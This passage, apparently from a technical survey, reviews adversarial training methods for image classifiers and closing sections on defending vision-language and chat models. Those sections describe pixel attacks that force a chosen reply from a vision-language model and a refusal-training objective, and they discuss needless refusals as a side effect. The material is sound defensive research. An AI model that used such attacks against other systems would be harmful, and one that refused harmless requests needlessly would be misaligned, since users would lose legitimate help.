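They blamed batch normalisation. This layer subtracts each feature's average over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. After training, it uses running averages collected from the training batches. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 2, so after the subtraction a typical clean image gets −1 instead of 0.

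AdvProp gives the network two sets of batch normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. Clean images pass through the main set, while adversarial images pass through an auxiliary set, which the attack also uses to generate them. After training, the engineer deletes the auxiliary set, so the final network is no larger than an ordinary one.

With this change, the ResNet-50 gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy instead of losing 3.2. EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, gained more, with clean accuracy rising from 84.5% to 85.2%. Its gains were larger still on shifted images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, its accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

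The attacks were mild, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 4/255, whereas earlier researchers who saw only harm had used 16/255. The smallest EfficientNet did best with the weakest attack (77.6%, against 77.1% with the strongest), and the largest did best with the strongest. EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% with a single set of normalisation layers, so splitting them hardly affected clean accuracy for a large network and a mild attack, although it still added 4.3 points on ImageNet-A.

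Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, showed that mixed averages are not the problem. They trained a ResNet-50 with shared averages but a separate learned scale and offset for each kind of image, and it matched AdvProp. They also tried layer normalisation, which cannot mix the two kinds because it normalises each image by itself, but the network still lost almost all its robustness when both kinds shared every parameter. The network seems to need a few separate parameters for each kind of image.

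Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, so they have no batch normalisation layers for AdvProp to split. AdvProp with a five-step attack also takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to reduce this. Shortening AdvProp to 15 passes through the data, to match the computation used in ordinary training, reduced its accuracy to 66.8%, so Fast AdvProp redesigns the adversarial part instead. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on ResNet-50, AdvProp gained 1.5 points over ordinary training and Fast AdvProp gained 0.5.

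### The pyramid attack

Herrmann and colleagues kept the combined loss, with an added penalty on large weights, but changed the shape of the perturbation. An ordinary attack can alter every pixel independently. If the budget is large, it can destroy the object in the picture, and training on such images harms the network. Making a photograph brighter also changes every pixel, often by a lot, but the object stays recognisable because the pixels all change together. The pyramid attack combines small independent changes with large changes that whole squares of pixels share:

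$$x^a = \mathrm{clip}\left(x + \sum_{s} m_s \,\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}(\delta_s)\right).$$

Here $s$ is the side of the squares in pixels, and $\delta_s$ has one value per colour channel for each square. The inner clip limits each value to $\epsilon = 6/255$, the multiplier $m_s$ then enlarges it, and the outer clip keeps the image within the valid brightness range. The default attack has three levels, shown here for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

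| Square | Multiplier | Largest change | Free values per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 20 | 120/255 | 7 × 7 = 49 |
| 16 by 16 | 10 | 60/255 | 14 × 14 = 196 |
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 6/255 | 224 × 224 = 50,176 |

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 out of 255, and the attack assigns 3, −2 and 5 to the three squares that contain it, from the coarsest to the finest. The new value is $100 + 20 \times 3 - 10 \times 2 + 5 = 145$. The coarsest level adds the same 60 to all 1,024 pixels in its square, so it preserves the edges inside that square. This level can change a pixel by almost half the brightness range, but it has only 49 values per channel, which is too few to create a new object.

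The attack finds these values with PGD. The gradient for a shared value is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels in its square, times the multiplier, so one backward pass gives the gradients for all three levels. In ViT-B/16, the network that Herrmann and colleagues mainly used, each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, so each value at the middle level shifts the colour of one whole token.

### Random labels and matched Dropout

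When the attack on a transformer raised the loss on the correct label, Herrmann and colleagues saw severe label leaking, as also happens in FGSM training. They therefore pick a random label for each image and have the attack lower the loss on that label instead. The attack's direction then depends mostly on a label unrelated to the correct one. The training step still uses the correct label, so the attack only approximates the maximum in the objective.

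Pyramid adversarial training also changes how Dropout is applied, along with a related technique, stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers during training. Researchers usually turn both off for adversarial images. When the two losses are combined, the clean loss then updates only part of the network, while the adversarial loss updates all of it. Since the complete network classifies images after training, this favours performance on adversarial images over clean ones. Matched Dropout instead draws one random configuration and uses it for the attack, the clean loss and the adversarial loss.

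### Results on ViT-B/16

The table gives Herrmann and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone. ImageNet-C contains images with corruptions such as blur, snow and heavy compression. Its score is an error scaled to give AlexNet 100, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-Rendition contains cartoons, paintings and other depictions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and Stylized ImageNet contains photographs repainted to keep their shapes but not their textures. The pixel attack has a budget of 4/255. All attacks except those in the last two rows use matched Dropout.

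| Training | ImageNet | A | C (error) | Rendition | Sketch | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92 | 17.48 | 52.46 | 38.24 | 29.08 | 11.02 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | 17.81 | 52.83 | 39.01 | 29.26 | 12.11 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 19.15 | 52.49 | 39.78 | 30.30 | 11.64 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42 | 19.15 | 47.68 | 45.39 | 34.40 | 18.28 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | 22.99 | 44.99 | 47.66 | 36.77 | 19.14 |
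| Pixel attack, unmatched | 79.35 | 15.27 | 51.45 | 47.83 | 35.77 | 18.75 |
| Pyramid attack, unmatched | 79.43 | 14.13 | 54.70 | 52.34 | 40.25 | 22.34 |

Pyramid adversarial training improved every score, raising clean accuracy by 1.79 points and lowering corruption error by 7.5. Training with random noise of the same pyramid shape raised clean accuracy by only 0.14 points, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the changes adversarially.

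The pyramid structure matters more for clean images and ImageNet-A, where the pixel attack alone gave less than a third of the improvement, than for corruptions, renditions, sketches and stylized images, where it gave roughly two thirds or more. Strengthening the pixel attack does not make up the difference. As Herrmann and colleagues increased the size of the perturbations, networks trained on pixel attacks began to get worse, while those trained on pyramid attacks performed best when the perturbations were large.

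Most of the gain in clean accuracy seems to come from the middle level. Training against an attack that used only the 16 by 16 squares gave 81.20% accuracy on ImageNet, but the corruption error was 50.30, not much better than with ordinary training. Adding the pixel level raised accuracy to 81.65% and lowered the corruption error to 45.27. Adding the 32 by 32 squares as well helped very little, and a fourth level made both figures slightly worse.

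Without matched Dropout, a trade-off reappears. Pyramid training then has a clean accuracy of 79.43%, which is lower than ordinary training, and it also does worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. But its accuracy on ImageNet-Rendition rises to 52.34%, 14 points above ordinary training, and the gains on sketches and stylized images exceed 11 points. Robustness to distribution shift is therefore not a single quantity, because the same change can help with drawings and hurt with blurred or difficult photographs.

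Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a ViT-B/16 on adversarial images alone. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.8% on renditions and from 34.4% to 40.1% on sketches, but fell from 28.0% to 12.4% on ImageNet-A and from 64.5% to 55.4% on corrupted images. Unmatched pyramid training therefore looks like a weaker version of standard adversarial training. A plausible reason for the pattern is that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape, which drawings preserve, and less on the fine detail that helps with hard photographs.

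Herrmann and colleagues also set records for networks trained without extra data, with an error of 41.42 on ImageNet-C and accuracies of 53.92% on ImageNet-Rendition and 41.04% on ImageNet-Sketch. They chose the pre-processing, fine-tuning and Dropout settings separately for each dataset, so the three figures may not describe the same network. The main table uses the same settings throughout, so it is a better guide to what a user would get.

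### Other networks and training recipes

The gain carries over to several other networks, though it is usually smaller. Pyramid training raised the clean accuracy of MLP-Mixer, which relates image patches through fully connected layers instead of attention, from 78.27% to 79.29%, while training with the pixel attack lowered it to 77.17%. A ResNet-50 with AdvProp's split normalisation rose from 76.70% to 77.48%, hardly more than with the pixel attack. Mao and colleagues did not split the normalisation when they used pyramid training on a ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.46%. Keeping the split is therefore probably better for convolutional networks.

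More training data reduced the gain but did not remove it. Herrmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with pyramid attacks on the much larger ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet images at a higher resolution. Compared with training without the attacks, this raised accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35% on ImageNet and from 55.77% to 62.44% on ImageNet-A.

The training recipe also makes a large difference. Mao and colleagues used nearly the same recipe as Herrmann and colleagues and report nearly the same gain for ViT-B/16, from 79.91% to 81.68%. Rebuffi and colleagues used a stronger one, with 300 passes through the data, blended images and averaged weights. Their ordinary ViT-B/16 already scored 82.64%, and pyramid training raised this to only 83.14%. The stronger recipe alone raised accuracy more than pyramid training had in the original experiment. Pyramid training still helped on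 shifted images, adding 3.8 points on renditions and 4.7 on ImageNet-A.

Rebuffi and colleagues then got a larger gain with a simpler method. A ViT has a class token, an extra token that does not come from any part of the image. Their method uses separate class tokens for clean and adversarial images and shares everything else, which adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. Even with an ordinary two-step pixel attack, clean accuracy reached 83.56%, or 83.76% with slightly more weight on the adversarial loss.

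With separate tokens, the pyramid shape hardly mattered. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged accuracy over ImageNet and seven variants of it, and got 60.49% with the pyramid attack and 60.56% with the pixel attack. For each attack, they blended the two tokens and picked the blend with the best average on these same test images, so such a small difference is not meaningful. The pyramid shape and the separate tokens may solve the same problem, which is how to learn from adversarial images without making the network worse on clean ones. Nobody has shown this directly, and Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theory of why so few parameters make such a difference.

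Discrete adversarial training, introduced by Mao and colleagues, changes the kind of perturbation even more. It passes each image through a generative model that rebuilds it from a fixed vocabulary of small visual pieces. The attack shifts the image slightly so that the generative model changes some of the pieces it picks, about 4% at the default strength. On ViT-B/16, this gave slightly lower clean accuracy than pyramid training, at 81.46%, but higher accuracy on ImageNet-A, at 30.15% compared with 23.18%. Because it needs only one attack step, it takes 3.5 times as much computing as ordinary training.

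### One pattern for every image

Pyramid training with five attack steps takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. The attack needs five forward and backward passes, and the training step counts as two more because it uses both clean and altered images. Herrmann and colleagues report that training the ordinary ViT-B/16 for longer did not improve it, so the extra computation alone does not explain their gain.

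Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, removed the separate attack. They learn a single pyramid pattern, $\delta$, and add it to every image in the dataset:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The maximum is now outside the average, so the attacker must use one pattern for all images and can never do better than an attacker who adapts to each image. However, the pattern needs no passes of its own. Each training step adds the current pattern to a batch, then uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the pattern. Free adversarial training, described in the previous section, saves computation in the same way but uses each batch several times. That is unnecessary here because the whole dataset shares one pattern. The only extra computation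 comes from the doubled batch, so training takes about twice as long as usual.

Chiang and colleagues tested this on ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, using eight A100 GPUs. Weak augmentation means crops and flips. Strong augmentation, used in the last four columns, adds random distortions and blended images. The ImageNet-C errors from Chiang and colleagues are not comparable with those from Herrmann and colleagues, since a less accurate network should not have a much lower error.

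| Training | Hours | Clean, weak | Clean, strong | A | C (error) | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 72.90 | 79.84 | 27.52 | 42.18 | 33.65 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 36.5 | 73.52 | 79.46 | 26.48 | 40.39 | 35.34 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 61.8 | 74.68 | 80.19 | 30.09 | 38.91 | 37.75 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 88.9 | 74.18 | 80.10 | 30.04 | 38.84 | 38.63 |
| Universal, 8/255 | 26.6 | 74.57 | 80.28 | 29.08 | 41.02 | 35.45 |
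| Universal, 12/255 | 26.6 | – | 80.04 | 28.21 | 40.37 | 37.05 |

With strong augmentation, the universal pattern raised clean accuracy by 0.44 points and the five-step attack raised it by 0.26. The difference is about 90 of the 50,000 test images. Chiang and colleagues also chose the universal budget by its score on those images, so the two methods are best treated as equal on clean accuracy. The time saving is much clearer, since the universal pattern took 26.6 hours and the five-step attack took 88.9.

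Training with the five-step attack still gave better results than training with the universal pattern on all five shifted test sets, at both budgets. On renditions, the universal pattern achieved about a third of the five-step gain at 8/255 and about two thirds at 12/255. One-step pyramid training looks like a poor choice because it takes longer than the universal version and lowered clean accuracy.

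Both the pyramid shape and the clean images were necessary. A universal pattern without the coarse squares gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training at every budget reported. Training only on images with the pattern added reduced accuracy to 78.08%.

### Why were the later gains smaller?

Herrmann and colleagues gained 1.79 points, but Chiang and colleagues gained only 0.26 with five-step pyramid training. Chiang and colleagues' smaller network may not explain the difference, because Herrmann and colleagues also gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the augmentation, with ViT-Ti/16, which is smaller still.

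Augmentation explains more of the difference in gains. On the same ViT-S, training with the five-step attack gained 1.28 points with weak augmentation and 0.26 with strong. The result of Rebuffi and colleagues also supports this, because their network was the original ViT-B/16 and only the training recipe had improved. Adversarial images and ordinary augmentation both discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely, so a network trained with plenty of one benefits less from the other.

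This also explains why two networks with almost the same starting accuracy gained different amounts. Herrmann and colleagues' ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 79.92%, and Chiang and colleagues' ordinary ViT-S scored 79.84%. But ViT-B/16 is much larger, and the better recipe later took it to 82.64% without any attack, so the original version had a lot of room to improve. I expect a well-tuned network to gain closer to half a point than two points. Chiang and colleagues also don't list Dropout among their settings, so matched Dropout may have played no part in their results.

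How pyramid training improves accuracy is still unclear. Herrmann and colleagues found that its perturbations consist mostly of low frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image, and that the trained network resists low-frequency noise better than one trained on pixel attacks, as one would expect from the coarse squares. They also found that the network spreads its attention more evenly over the image, and suggested that it makes better use of context. But Chiang and colleagues found sparse attention in their own network, so attention maps are weak evidence of how the training works.

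Chiang and colleagues also tested whether the method finds flatter minima, as adversarial weight perturbation is designed to do, and found that it doesn't. Five-step pyramid training led to sharper minima than ordinary training, and the universal version left the sharpness about the same, yet both improved accuracy. The universal attack also fooled the network much less often during training than the per-image attack did, so clean accuracy can improve without a strong attack.

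### Does it protect against attackers?

There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for a pyramid-trained network. Mao and colleagues tested such a network with FGSM, the single-step attack, and its accuracy was 50.36%, compared with 44.32% for an ordinary ViT-B/16. On DamageNet, a fixed collection of adversarial images made to transfer between networks, accuracy was practically the same, at 45.53% for the pyramid-trained network and 45.24% for the ordinary one.

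The FGSM result is weak evidence of robustness. In the same comparison, a ViT trained with AdvProp scored 72.38% under FGSM but only 45.48% on DamageNet. Its FGSM score was only seven points below its clean accuracy, which suggests that it had learned to cope with this particular attack, as networks trained on FGSM examples often do. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own method, but at budgets of 1/255 and below, well under the 4/255 usually used for ImageNet.

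Experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues give more reason for doubt. They trained a ViT-B/16 on both clean images and pixel attacks, using the same parameters for both. It classified 82.37% of clean images correctly but 0% under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255. They did not attack their pyramid-trained network, which was trained on different perturbations, so its robust accuracy may not be exactly zero. But the result shows that training partly on adversarial images does not guarantee any protection.

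The network with two class tokens shows the separation between accuracy and robustness unusually clearly. With the clean token, it scored 83.56% on clean images and 0.01% under attack. With the adversarial token, it scored 77.69% and 49.87%. Standard adversarial training gave 76.88% and 56.19%, so a network trained only for robustness is still the better defence.

Pyramid training has not become a standard part of training vision transformers. The main follow-up studies date from 2022 and 2023, and uses since 2024 are hard to find. Chiang and colleagues attributed the slow adoption of such methods to the sevenfold increase in computation, most of which their universal version avoids. The small gains on well-tuned networks are probably another reason, at least for users who care mainly about clean accuracy.

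## Does the protection hold against attacks not used in training?

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the changes that the training attack is allowed to make, and the network often still fails on other changes.

The two-input linear model from the earlier worked example shows why. After one adversarial step its weights were $(2.14, -0.58)$, and no change of up to 0.25 per value could make it misclassify the input $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its clean score on this input is 0.78, and an l-infinity attack lowers the score by 2.72 times the budget, so a budget of 0.29 makes the score negative. An attacker limited by the total change, rather than the change to each value, can succeed without a larger total. Changing both values by 0.25 is a total change of 0.5, and putting all of it into the first value, which has the larger weight, lowers the score by 1.07, to $-0.29$.

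The second attacker has a budget in the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the l-infinity limit, gives an l1 norm of 96. An l1 budget of 12 rules this out, but it lets the attacker change 12 values by the full brightness range, which is 32 times the l-infinity limit. So each attacker can make some changes that the other cannot.

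### When robustness to both is impossible

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resisting one kind of attack can mean failing against another. They used the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ and many weak features that lean slightly towards the label. The l-infinity attacker has a budget of $2\eta$, enough to reverse all the weak features, and the l1 attacker has a budget of 2, enough to flip the strong one. For every classifier,

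$$\text{accuracy under l-infinity} + \text{accuracy under l1} \le 1 .$$

Guessing at random already gives 50% under each attack, so no classifier has a better average.

The proof uses two attacks that produce indistinguishable inputs from examples with opposite labels. If the label is $+1$, the l-infinity attacker can leave the strong feature at its usual $+1$ and make the weak ones lean towards $-1$. If the label is $-1$, the weak features already lean that way, and the l1 attacker can flip the strong feature to $+1$. Any answer the classifier gives to such an input is therefore right for one label and wrong for the other.

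With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, as before, a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack but falls to 0% under the l1 attack. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands the l1 attack, because a change of 2 hardly affects a sum that is typically 300, but it fails under the l-infinity attack, which reverses the sum's sign.

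A second theorem gives a similar result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their task is much simpler than classifying real data, so the theorems don't prove that the same choice is unavoidable for photographs.

### Training on several attacks

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. They compared two ways of training on several attacks. The "average" method trains on the adversarial examples from every attack, while "worst" trains only on the example with the highest loss for each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images, with budgets of 4/255 in l-infinity and about 7.8 in l1. The last column counts an image as correct only if both attacks fail.

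| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Worst | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training against l1 attacks protected against l-infinity attacks much better than the reverse. Training on both attacks lowered accuracy against each by about four to seven percentage points, compared with training on that attack alone. Protection transferred less well between l-infinity changes and rotations or shifts. The network trained on l-infinity attacks had only 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity change and a small rotation or shift, and a network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy against l-infinity changes.

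An attacker can also combine attacks instead of choosing one. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation or shift with a weaker l-infinity change, the accuracy of a network trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l1 and l-infinity changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They proved that mixing those two gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini and colleagues improved the attack used in training. Running a separate PGD attack for each norm doesn't allow switching between norms during an attack. Their method, multi steepest descent, computes one gradient per step, tries a step in each norm from the same point, projects each result back to that norm's budget, and continues from the one with the highest loss. This takes extra forward passes but no extra backward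 passes. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| l2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| l1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Worst | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
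| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with l-infinity training, multi steepest descent lowered l-infinity robustness by less than three percentage points and clean accuracy by about two, but tripled accuracy against all three attacks. The gain outweighs the losses, although Maini and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images and did not use AutoAttack.

The l1 row is very different from Tramèr and Boneh's. The larger budget probably accounts for some of the difference, but the training attack may matter more. Maini and colleagues' network resisted l1 PGD reasonably well but failed against gradient-free attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had met a similar problem. When their l1 attack changed a fixed number of pixels per step, the network trained on it did not become robust in general, so they had to vary the number at random.

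On MNIST, networks trained against l-infinity attacks learn brightness thresholds that can also make them look more robust under PGD than they are. A larger change to one dark pixel can cross the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD can't find the right pixel. Such a network kept 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms learned the same thresholds, and the better one reached only 52.4% accuracy against the three together. Training with a strong gradient attack can therefore still produce a network whose gradients don't reveal its weaknesses, which is a reason to test with other kinds of attack even after PGD training.

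### Attacks that nobody trained on

Multi-norm training still assumes that the defender knows the attacks in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* drops this assumption. The original version by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) is quite different from the expanded revision by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, but both use attacks such as adversarial snow, warping, and changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form. An optimiser chooses the details, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

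Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. For each attack, they scored a network's accuracy over six attack strengths as a percentage of the best accuracy they got by training on that attack. Raising the l-infinity training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the l-infinity score from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average score on six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Choosing between these networks by l-infinity score alone would therefore favour the one that is weaker against unforeseen attacks. Training on l2 attacks did better, with a best unforeseen score of 50.7. Training on l2 and l-infinity attacks together reached 50.9 but took twice as much computation.

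Kaufmann and colleagues built 18 new attacks, adapted one more, and chose eight of them for a benchmark on the full ImageNet. The benchmark score is the average accuracy under those eight attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | l2, budget 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
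| ConvNeXt-base | l-infinity | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base | l-infinity | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks it never used. An undefended ConvNeXt of the same size scored 9.7%, less than half the score of the adversarially trained one in the table. But the protection varies widely between attacks. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt kept 47.9% accuracy when the attack overlaid a wood-grain pattern and 2.5% when it overlaid coloured polygons.

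Size and pretraining matter too. The large ConvNeXt-V2 has no defence and no l-infinity robustness, yet it beats both adversarially trained ResNets on the unforeseen attacks. The best network in the comparison is DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on a huge set of unlabelled images, but even it is right only 27.7% of the time under these attacks.

Adding ordinary data augmentation to adversarial training looks promising. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures such as fractals, scored only 15.0% by itself on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. But adding it to TRADES at 8/255 raised the unforeseen score from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues also report an increase from 21.4% to 51.1% for a method that learns noise to cover several norms. That gain is probably overstated, because elsewhere in the paper the same architecture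 scores 45.8% with plain l2 training.

### Training on a perceptual distance

Pixel norms are a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values a lot, and hardly anyone would see it. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced the norm with a distance that follows human judgement more closely. They pass both images through a neural network, rescale the activations in each layer, and join them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The distance is

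$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Training then uses the usual min-max objective, where the allowed set contains every image within a fixed distance $d$ of the original. The network that supplies $\phi$ can be the classifier itself or a separate network.

To test whether the distance reflects what people see, the researchers showed online participants pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. The average distance for an attack correlated with how often people noticed it, with a coefficient of 0.94 when AlexNet supplied the activations. The answers also let the researchers set budgets at which different attacks are about equally visible.

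The table gives accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet at these matched budgets. The "all five" column gives the share of images classified correctly under every attack to its left, and the last column gives accuracy against the researchers' own strongest attack within the perceptual distance.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | Warping | JPEG | l2 | l-infinity | All five | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
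| Ordinary | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 37.5 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 2.9 | 65.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, and the resulting network's accuracy against all of them together is more than twice that of the next best network. It is not the best defence against any single attack, and it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Its advantage comes mostly from not being very weak against any of the five.

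This may explain why the gain from perceptual training looked smaller when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on their own attacks. Their score is an average over attacks, which hides the ones a network resists poorly. Perceptual training scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against norm-bounded attacks. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5%.

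The advantage also shrinks on CIFAR-10. Perceptual training with the classifier's own activations had 21.9% accuracy against four attacks together. Training on the worst of those four gave 21.4% and slightly better clean accuracy, but took four times as long. Using AlexNet's activations for perceptual training raised accuracy against the four attacks to 27.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 71.6%.

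The last column shows that even the best ImageNet network had only 2.4% accuracy against the perceptual attack, which is no more visible than the other attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained on a faster version of the same attack, so the set of allowed perturbations may be too large for this kind of training to cover.

### Patches and masks

Adversarial patches are plainly visible, so perceptual training does not cover them. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, built an attack that optimises both the pattern and the position of a patch, and trained networks on the patched images. They optimised position because a network could learn to ignore a place where patches always appeared. They report much better robustness to patches on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with no loss of clean accuracy.

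Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, but it did not here. A plausible reason is that a small patch leaves most of the image unchanged, so the network can still use fine detail elsewhere. As with PGD training, a stronger attack might still find patches that fool the network, and only a proof of the kind available for smoothed vision transformers can rule this out.

Fine-tuning on one visible pattern can also fail to protect a network against a slightly different one. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on ImageNet images, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks then resisted masks with new shapes but not masks in new colours. Six human participants averaged over 93% accuracy on a ten-class version of the task, even with the most opaque masks.

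### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes an image through an encoder, which turns it into vectors, and a language model then reads these vectors together with the user's text. An attacker can change the pixels to control what the language model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a defence in 2024 that retrains only the encoder. It needs no labels, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\right],$$

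where $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. An altered image should get nearly the same vectors that the original encoder gave the clean image. The language model can then use the new encoder without any retraining.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The first had no adversarial training. The second, FARE, used an encoder adversarially retrained on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The third, Delta2, had adversarial training at 8/255 both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions. Under attack, they averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 across four captioning and question-answering tests. The FARE encoder's adversarial training included no captions or questions, so some of the protection carried over to new tasks. Adversarially training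 the whole system produced a much larger gain.

The same study tested whether extra computation when a model is used can add protection. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier found that longer reasoning helps language models resist many text attacks but helps little against altered images. On a fixed set of such images, the attack success rate against a version of o1 fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning effort tested.

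McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model must already be fairly robust before it can apply its instructions to an altered image. They added a warning to the prompt that text inside the image should not influence the answer, then used PGD to change the image by up to 16/255, twice the budget in Delta2's training, to force a particular reply. A higher attacker's loss means the forced reply is less likely. The warning raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2, but hardly changed it for FARE (7.0 and 7.2). The attack on ordinary LLaVA succeeded despite the warning.

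These figures are averages of two runs on models that differ in more than their robustness. A second comparison is better controlled because it uses the same model, InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, before and after its encoder was adversarially retrained. Longer reasoning on altered images helped the model little before the retraining but significantly afterwards.

Successful attacks on the robust models also changed the images more visibly. To make Delta2 call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball look boxy, whereas faint noise was enough to fool ordinary LLaVA. Bartoldson and colleagues saw the same kind of visible change in successful attacks on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers.

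### Language models

For language models, researchers often perturb the word vectors instead of the words. Searching for the worst-case sentence takes many trials, but one backward pass gives the gradient for all the vectors, so PGD works much as it does on images. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes an early use of this method with models such as BERT, where the perturbations act as a regulariser.

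For a chat model, the usual aim is that it should keep refusing harmful requests under attack. A typical objective has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta, \text{refusal})\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[L(\theta, e(x), \text{helpful answer})\right],$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of word vectors. Without the second part, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

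Even with it, the training naturally tends to cause needless refusals. The first part enlarges the region around each harmful request in which the model refuses, and some harmless requests lie close by. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is worded much like a question about violence. A larger $\epsilon$ makes such mistakes more likely, while a larger $\lambda$ and more borderline harmless examples make them less likely. This is the language-model version of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, so a low attack success rate means little unless the developer also reports how often the model refuses harmless requests.

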